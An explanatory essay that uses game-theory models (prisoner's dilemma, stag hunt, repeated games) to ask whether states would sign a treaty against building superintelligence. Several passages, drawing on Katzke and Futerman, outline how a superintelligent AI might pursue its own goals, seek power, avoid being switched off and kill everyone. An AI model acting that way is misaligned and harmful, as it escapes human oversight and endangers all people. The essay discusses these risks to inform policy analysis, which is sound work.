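# Would rational states sign a treaty to prevent human extinction from AI, and when do states depart from rationality?

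## What does it mean to say that rational states would sign?

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but companies in the United States and China are trying to, and some leading AI researchers think it could escape human control and kill everyone. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. A ban in one country would not stop development in others, so the proposal usually takes the form of an international treaty.

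*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that states would sign. A government that understood the danger from AI would have no reason to press ahead, and would want to join a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for its own survival. Even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war.

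Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought in 2024 that hopes of a treaty were fanciful. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes his argument that any government alert enough to fear superintelligence would also see that a lag of a few months could leave it behind for good. Each side would then be tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Many critics of a ban similarly reason that a state gains by racing whatever its rival does, even if both know that the race may end in catastrophe.

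Part of this disagreement is about the odds. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a state might race if it believed that superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of bringing its maker wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but replies that the real odds are nothing like that. The confident version of the claim that rational states would sign therefore applies to states that share this view of the odds, and a state can be rational without sharing it.

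### How people could lose control, and what a treaty would forbid

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues its own goals and people can no longer stop or correct it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes how this could happen. A superintelligence worth racing for would probably pursue goals on its own, since much of its military value would come from doing so. Its developers would have to specify those goals adequately, and even if they did, training could still give the system different ones. A wide range of goals, including harmless-looking ones, would give a capable system reason to seek power and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. If the system could also overwhelm the world's armies, as advocates of a race expect, nobody could reverse the mistake, and humanity would survive only if the system's goals happened to allow it.

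Experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race plausibly makes this more likely, because competitors move money and staff from research on control to research on capabilities, and because very fast progress leaves little time to devise new methods of control. If a state won the race but lost control of its AI, its people would die along with everyone else, so a treaty looks like something even a selfish government might want.

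Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose such a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed safely. People would keep the AI applications that are safe today. Because the parties do not trust one another, much of the proposal concerns how each would verify that the others comply.

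### What makes a state rational

Economists and political scientists commonly call an actor rational if it picks the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents maximizing expected value as the basic rule for choosing under uncertainty. A rational state is one that behaves like a single actor and follows this rule, given its aims and beliefs.

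Among those aims, many scholars of international relations put survival first. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that no nation outlives humanity, so a threat to humanity is a threat to every nation. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise but show with an example that a state that puts survival first may still risk human extinction. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, which would end the human race. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. The American government regards these two outcomes as equally bad. If each has a value of 0 and any other outcome has a value of 1, building has an expected value of 0.9 and holding back 0.8, so the rational choice is to build.

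The answer depends on the assumptions. If the government thought Chinese dominance only a third as bad as extinction, and gave China the same 10 per cent chance of losing control, the expected loss from holding back would be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓), or 0.08. That is less than the 0.10 it risks by building, so it would hold back. The 20 per cent chance of a Chinese superintelligence also assumes there is no treaty. If an agreement cut that chance below 10 per cent, the government would stop even with its original fears and ranking of outcomes.

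People who say that rational states would sign often use "rational" to mean three things at once: that a government chooses well given its aims and beliefs, that its beliefs fit the evidence, and that its choices serve the long-run interest of its citizens. The definition above covers only the first. Ministers might believe in the 95-to-5 odds although their own scientists have strong evidence of far worse ones. If they race, their choice follows from their beliefs, and the mistake is in those beliefs. Another government might judge the danger correctly but care most about the next election. Roussel and colleagues model each nation as a rational actor, but they point out that an American ruling party is also trying to keep the presidency every four years, which may pull policy away from the nation's long-term interest. A ruler who would rather gamble with everyone's life than lose office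 may be well informed and rational and still make choices that are disastrous for the country.

Some scholars use a stricter definition of rationality. In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from real deliberation, and they conclude that most states are rational most of the time. They reject expected value as a test because, they argue, nobody can determine the probabilities of events in international politics. In *What Makes a State Rational?*, a review of the book, Gluck (2023) replies that some events are clearly more likely than others, so the United States does better to prepare for a terrorist attack than for a British landing in Massachusetts. Gluck also finds the case studies thin. In the one on the escalation in Vietnam, Mearsheimer and Rosato report that advisers met President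 Johnson but say almost nothing about what was discussed.

Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right that most states are rational, most states might not sign. They judge whether a decision is rational by how officials reached it, not by how it turned out. A cabinet could debate freely, rely on a respectable theory about the balance of power, and decide to race to build AI, and its decision would still meet their standard.

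### Best responses, equilibria and the four payoffs

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the chance that China builds is a fixed number. In practice, China also chooses whether to build, and its choice depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. Game theory studies choices that depend on one another. A best response is the action with the highest expected value given the other side's choice. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, such as a ruinous race in which neither state would do better by stopping alone.

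No authority stands above states to make them comply with treaties. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that states therefore cannot guarantee their promises, and that the possibility of a breach can block cooperation that would leave all of them better off. So a lasting treaty has to be an equilibrium, a self-enforcing agreement that each party keeps out of its own interest. Inspections and penalties can help create that interest if the parties would want to carry them out when the time came.

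Most simple models of the AI race give two states two choices each. To race is to develop at full speed with less safety; to pause is to hold back until development is safe. Four payoffs describe a state's position:

- Temptation (T): it races while its rival pauses.
- Reward (R): both pause.
- Punishment (P): both race.
- Sucker's payoff (S): it pauses while its rival races.

The order of the four payoffs determines which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the order is T > R > P > S, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters. The first number in each cell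 is State A's payoff, and the second is State B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore A's best response in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives them 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

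Swapping the two highest payoffs, so that R is larger than T, turns the game into a stag hunt. In the story, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In the AI version, a state would rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it first and risk losing control of it.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
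| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best response is now to do whatever B does. Both states pausing is an equilibrium, and so is both racing, but each state prefers that both pause.

In the game called harmony, each side does best by pausing, whatever its rival does. In deadlock, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause. Oye's example is the United States and the Soviet Union, which would have been in deadlock if both had preferred an arms race to arms control.

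### Three claims in one

To say that rational states would sign is to claim that both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, that neither would gain by breaking the pause, and that they would actually reach it. The four games differ in which of these claims hold.

| Game | Do both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race? | Would a state gain by breaking the pause? | Would they reach it in a single play? |
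|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stag hunt | Yes | No | Only if each expects the other to pause |
| Harmony | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadlock | No | Yes | No |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both governments could sincerely say that they would rather nobody built superintelligence, and both would still cheat on the pause. Speeches and polls that show widespread fear of extinction are therefore evidence of what people prefer, but weak evidence that a treaty would hold.

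In the stag hunt, a pause would hold once both states began it, but it may never begin. When a game has two equilibria, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, the concept of equilibrium doesn't give an obvious prediction, and something else has to lead the players to expect the same one. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, the stag hunt table gives A an expected payoff of 4q from pausing and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. Pausing is better only if q is above two-thirds. If A thinks B is equally likely to pause or race, A would race, even though it wants a mutual pause and would keep to one. The worse it is for A to pause alone, the more confident A must be that B will pause too.

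All of these answers can occur in one model, depending on the level of risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At moderate risk, both are equilibria, so equally rational firms with the same payoffs might do either. At high risk, only restraint is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

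It is hard to tell from conduct alone which game two states are playing. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Oye therefore warned that anyone who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a deal they both wanted. What a treaty would have to do depends on the game. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma need inspections and penalties that make cheating unprofitable. In a stag hunt, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, a treaty strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will cooperate, and the hard part is making them sure. Governments in deadlock will not sign anything until they change their view of the danger or the prize.

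## Is the race to superintelligence a prisoner's dilemma?

The answer depends mainly on how much better it is for a state to build superintelligence first than to have a rival do so, and on how bad losing control of it would be for that state, relative to the value of winning safely. If the advantage of winning is large and the harm from losing control is small, a state gains by racing while its rival pauses, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is large enough, a state does better to pause if its rival also pauses, and the game is usually a stag hunt. Researchers put the dividing line in different places, partly because they mean different things by a pause. In their simplest models, each state chooses only once, so neither can punish the other later for cheating.

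### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that later researchers have used as a starting point. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, using the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

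Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability and that all n teams choose the same level of safety, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the added danger in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en) and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

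When two bitter enemies race with e and µ both equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each side's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. But neither would stick to full safety, because the first to lower its safety level would gain. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two options.

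Halving the enmity in this example removes the risk, while with five bitter enemies instead of two, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. More surprisingly, it rises to about 67 per cent if the two enemies can see each other's capabilities, because the leader cuts its precautions whenever it sees that its rival is close behind.

### When the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost

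Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Seventy-five years later, three RAND researchers applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them builds AGI. The first country gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra danger. A country's expected payoffs are then:

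- Both hold back: 0.5A + 0.5B
- It accelerates alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- Both accelerate: 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- It holds back alone: xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, which is the second payoff minus the first. Here 0.5 − x is the extra chance of coming first, and A − B is how much coming first is worth. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if their product is larger than c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

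Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The product is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The cost c can be an expected loss, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 in a catastrophe would make c equal to 3.

| A country's payoff | c = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | c = 3 (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |

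In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates does 1.6 better by accelerating too than by holding back. The cost c cancels out of this comparison because the rival's acceleration already imposes it on both countries. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium however bad the catastrophe. This follows from the assumption, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations, that one reckless country does as much damage as two. If a second accelerating country added more than 1.6 to the cost, a country whose rival accelerates would do better to hold back.

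### If nobody builds it

In both models so far, somebody always builds the AI. Even if both countries hold back, either may still lose, so fear of the rival's victory adds to the temptation to race. A ban that both sides keep would remove that fear.

Suppose the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0 to a state, winning the race is worth W, a rival's victory is worth −L, and doom, in which everyone dies, is worth −D. Whoever builds superintelligence has a probability p of losing control of it, which leads to doom. A state that breaks the ban while its rival keeps it has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD. If p is greater than W/(W + D), this payoff is negative and the state does better to keep the ban.

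| How many times as bad doom is as winning is good | Risk above which a state would keep the ban if its rival did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

When the risk is below the dividing line, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if losing is at least as bad as winning is good. If losing is less bad than that, a very low risk produces deadlock, because both states prefer a race to a ban. When the risk is above the line, the game is a stag hunt, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that races.

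L does not appear in the formula because a state deciding whether to break a ban that its rival is keeping compares a gamble on winning with the status quo, and the rival's victory is not a possible outcome. An American government that fears a Chinese superintelligence therefore has no extra reason to cheat on a ban that it believes China is keeping. Its fear matters when it doubts that China is complying, because the more it fears a Chinese superintelligence, the worse it would be to hold back alone.

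### Four possible worlds

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can be ahead of the other, and it is uncertain how much capability superintelligence requires. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and both sides lose C in a catastrophe. If a racing state wins, it causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state is slower but never causes a catastrophe if it wins. When the states are equally capable and uncertainty is fairly low (σ = 0.1), a racing state beats a pausing one 81.8 per cent of the time.

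Suppose that the winner takes everything, so that a safe defeat is worth 0. If both states pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pauser gets 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two are equal when C is about 1.6. If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C, while a state that pauses against a racer gets 0.182 − 0.123C. Those two are equal when C is about 8.9. The formulas give these payoffs at three levels of the catastrophe cost:

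| A state's payoff | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races against a pauser | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses against a racer | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

At a cost of 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues use the name Preemption for the region where racing is the only equilibrium. At a cost of 4, each state does best to copy the other, and the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. At a cost of 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, which they call Safe Harmony. Safe Harmony can arise in this model but not in the RAND model, because here a second racer adds to the danger. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent if one state races and 15 per cent if both do.

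In the fourth world, Subversion, only the weaker state races. Suppose one state leads by enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. By the model's formulas, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once the catastrophe cost exceeds about 1.4. The laggard would probably lose if both paused, so it keeps racing even when the leader pauses, until the cost exceeds about 3.6.

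These thresholds depend considerably on the uncertainty and the winner's advantage. If the uncertainty doubles, a racer beats a pauser only 68 per cent of the time, and the two thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. If the uncertainty stays low but the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If the advantage is below about 0.39, equal rivals are never in a prisoner's dilemma.

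Roussel and colleagues call a pause a moratorium, but a state that pauses in their model still develops superintelligence, with full safety, and one state still wins. The payoff of 0.5 for a mutual pause represents each state's even chance of a safe victory. The model therefore describes an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully, and it shows little about whether states would keep a permanent ban.

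Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to Armstrong's than they suggest. They say theirs differs by allowing a catastrophe to be worse than a victory is good, but in both models the outcome depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than victory, relative to how much worse a safe defeat is than victory. For equal rivals at low uncertainty, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the first gap is about 2.6 times the second. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a ratio of 1, and in this model it always races.

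### How bad is extinction for a government?

Philosophers often argue that extinction is incomparably worse than losing the race because future generations would never live. Many governments give those generations little weight, so a harder test of the claim is whether it holds for a government that counts only its living citizens.

Officials already put a price on risks to their citizens' lives. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation, which uses it to judge safety rules, set it at $13.2 million for 2023. At $13 million each, the lives of some 340 million Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion, or well over a century of US economic output.

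Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more than governments now do to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if the analysis ignores future generations. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, which together imply at least a 17 per cent chance that a catastrophe will kill five billion or more people in the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American alive today has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

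At $13 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth $130,000 per person. This is only a rough guide, because the $13 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid tiny risks, and most people could not afford $130,000. Still, a government probably has reason to take extinction seriously even if it does not care about the distant future.

Such a government might still race. Suppose superintelligence would permanently double American output, now about $30 trillion a year. With future income discounted at 3 per cent a year, the gain is worth $1,000 trillion today. Extinction is then 4.4 times as bad as winning is good, and by the formula for a ban, the government would break a permanent ban if the risk of extinction were below about 19 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, it would do so even if its rival kept the ban. If superintelligence would multiply output by ten,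 the threshold rises to 67 per cent. That figure is too high, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich, but a large enough economic gain can outweigh a great many lives in this calculation.

The calculation changes if a treaty delays superintelligence instead of banning it permanently. Suppose a ten-year pause would make superintelligence safe, and the country would then enjoy the same doubling of output. Discounting reduces the value of that gain from $1,000 trillion to $744 trillion, so the government would gain only the $256 trillion difference by racing. It would break the pause only if the risk of extinction were below about 5 per cent. The government would therefore keep a pause at much lower levels of risk than a permanent ban, although extinction is just as bad in both cases.

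The same contrast explains why the models can give different results for identical inputs. If a catastrophe is 4.4 times as bad as winning is good and the risk is 15 per cent, a permanent ban is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the same numbers put equal rivals in a stag hunt, because a state that pauses keeps an even chance of winning. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to sign, if one expects the treaty to end with safe superintelligence and the other expects it to last for ever.

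### How much is winning worth?

Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who thought a treaty fanciful, argues for racing because he expects the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military lead. He compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. The usual argument for such an advantage is that AI systems doing AI research will build better systems, which will do the research faster still, so a lead of a few months will grow into a vast gap in capability. The leader can then use enormous numbers of AI workers to develop its economy and weapons.

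Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet. It would have to increase military capability suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to enable the winner to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first condition will hold. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was slightly behind, so the size of the lead matters. They argue that a large lead would be hard to get and keep. Catching up may be cheaper than pushing ahead. Even brilliant weapon designs need factories, and robotics has advanced slowly. Rivals can also steal the finished model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five means a company can withstand the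 best-resourced state attackers. And a state about to fall hopelessly behind might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

They grant that AI systems improving one another could produce a large lead. But such fast progress would also make the AI harder to control, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no military advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn these doubts into payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. Because a race makes catastrophe more likely, they cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone is still worth more than mutual restraint. The temptation to race alone disappears only when they lower its payoff to 3 because of their doubts about a decisive lead. Racing alone and mutual restraint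 are then tied, which would be a fragile basis for a treaty. But they subtract nothing from the lone racer's payoff for the risk of catastrophe, which it also faces. Any such deduction would make the game a stag hunt.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the second condition in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, and he intends the argument to cover superintelligence too. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and it has kept developing them despite American military superiority.

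The winner of the race could escape this kind of threat only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or building a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superb AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could also use decoys to make the task harder. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop the rival from smuggling small nuclear devices into the winner's territory. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that such defences cannot stop.

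If Fearon is right, winning the race to superintelligence would give a state limited leverage over the United States or China on anything either considered vital. This is a strong reply to the fear of outright conquest, but a weaker one to the fear of lesser losses, because Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize contested territory, such as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also does not know what could be done about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail another country's leaders.

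An AI too weak to defeat a nuclear power might still be able to exterminate humanity, so Fearon's argument can shrink the prize without shrinking the danger. Nuclear deterrence threatens people whom the attacker wants to keep alive, and an AI pursuing its own goals may not care about any. It also would not have to win a war. Fearon himself worries most about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and a pathogen does not need to overcome an army. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. One can therefore consistently believe that the winner's advantage is modest and that loss of control could kill everyone. If both are true, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

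Governments' beliefs about the prize may matter more than its true size. Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do. If leaders wrongly believe that superintelligence would let a rival disarm them, they may race or even attack.

### Do the reasons for racing also count against it?

Katzke and Futerman grant Aschenbrenner's premises and argue that they undermine his conclusion. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then a race makes both loss of control and war more likely. China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. It would not have this reason if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there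 would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the buildings, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. China might also choose not to attack because it thought it could win, but in that case the race would be close and there would be no time to spare for safety. Chinese espionage could also erase the American lead, and if China could not steal the research, it would have more reason to attack.

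The third danger arises after one state wins the race. A system that could overpower other states could also overpower its own country's courts, legislature and army, so the few people in charge of it could seize power. For example, an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the other races.

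Their argument shows that a bigger prize brings bigger dangers, but not that the dangers are big enough to make restraint the better choice. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, and they say that restraint is preferable if there is a "non-negligible" chance of any of the three dangers. But a non-negligible chance may not be enough. By the formula for a ban, a 1 per cent chance of doom deters a state from racing alone only if doom is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. The risk of war does strengthen their case. Suppose a race carried a 10 per cent chance of a war as ruinous as extinction and, if war was avoided, a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The total risk would be 19 per cent, which is just enough to deter the government that hoped to double its country's output.

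Another reply is that some leaders may value winning far more than their countries should. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention cures for diseases and treatments that counteract ageing among the benefits people expect from AGI. An elderly ruler might see a quick victory as his only chance of a much longer life, since a safe superintelligence in thirty years would come too late for him. The person who would hold the concentrated power would also see it as a benefit rather than a danger.

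A government might also fear subjugation as much as death. Katzke and Futerman's example of a state that rationally builds superintelligence despite a 10 per cent risk of extinction depends on this assumption. They contrast it with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity. Governments that disagree with him could still accept a treaty, because fear of subjugation is a reason to race only while they expect their rival to race.

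A more recent set of models is less encouraging. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition intensifies the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation emerge only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems with the wrong goals.

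Katzke and Futerman treat decisive weapons and pre-emptive attacks as reasons for restraint, whereas in Root's models they make restraint harder. Both can be right, because the danger of war makes a mutual race worse for everyone and so gives each state more to gain from an agreement, but a decisive weapon also makes it more tempting to break the agreement and more frightening to be the only one keeping it. A state risks losing control of its AI even when it races alone. If that risk is high enough, it can remove the temptation to cheat, which the prospect of a ruinous mutual race cannot do.

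## Can restraint last when either side could break it?

In most of the models so far, each state chooses only once. Real governments can watch each other for years and change course, so a state tempted to break a pause has to consider how its rival will respond. The threat of retaliation can make restraint last even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the threat does little to deter a state that can cheat and build superintelligence before its rival reacts.

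### How retaliation can sustain a pause

Suppose two states play a prisoner's dilemma every year. As in the earlier table, each gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race, and a state that races while the other pauses gets 4. Both follow a strategy called a grim trigger, which means they pause until the other side races, and then race forever. A state that breaks the pause gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year.

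Whether a state gains by cheating depends on how much it cares about those later years. Suppose each year's payoff counts δ times as much as the previous year's. Keeping the pause is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

| Weight on next year (δ) | Value of keeping the pause | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 22 |

The pause holds if δ is at least a half. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). A state may give the future little weight because it is impatient or because it doubts that there will be another round, and the mathematics is much the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the probability of another round the "shadow of the future".

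Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a far more general result. If two players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the other can force on it, which is 2 a year in this example, can be an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. The threats that sustain the outcome must be credible, meaning that the punisher would want to carry them out. In the prisoner's dilemma it would, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

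A permanent pause meets the theorem's conditions, but so do many other arrangements, including one in which A races almost one year in three and B never does. B would accept this because the alternative is a permanent race. Racing every year also remains an equilibrium, so repeating the prisoner's dilemma makes it resemble a stag hunt.

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game. Tit for Tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (2025). Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, though they found that the original set of entrants was especially favourable to it.

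In theory, the threat of retaliation stops working if both players know which round will be the last. Neither has anything to fear after that round, so both race in it. Since they will race in the last round whatever happens before it, they also race in the second-to-last, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. Real people usually cooperate in long games until the last few rounds, even when they know the length. With superintelligence, however, a player who succeeds in building it could make that round the last.

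### If the first success ends the game

Retaliation can deter a country from breaking an AI treaty only if its rival has a good chance of responding before the country succeeds. Partners in a trade agreement can retaliate a year after a violation, but a year after breaking an AI treaty, a country may have a decisive military lead, or its AI may have killed everyone.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND adapted their model to this problem. In each round, both countries choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and AGI arrives with probability 1 − p. If it arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of the single-round model. Otherwise, each country receives an interim return from the AI it already has, and they play again. The interim return is C if both hold back, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

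Suppose first that each country must stick to one pace until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

If C and F are equal, this is the same condition as in a single round, so playing many rounds makes no difference when countries cannot respond to each other. If they can respond, and both follow a grim trigger, restraint is an equilibrium if:

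c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

In the earlier example, the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), was 1.6. Without interim returns, the condition becomes c > 1.6(1 − p). At a shared cost of 1, the single-round game was a prisoner's dilemma, but with repetition, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round, 1 − p, is below 62.5 per cent. If the cost is only 0.1, that chance has to be below about 6 per cent.

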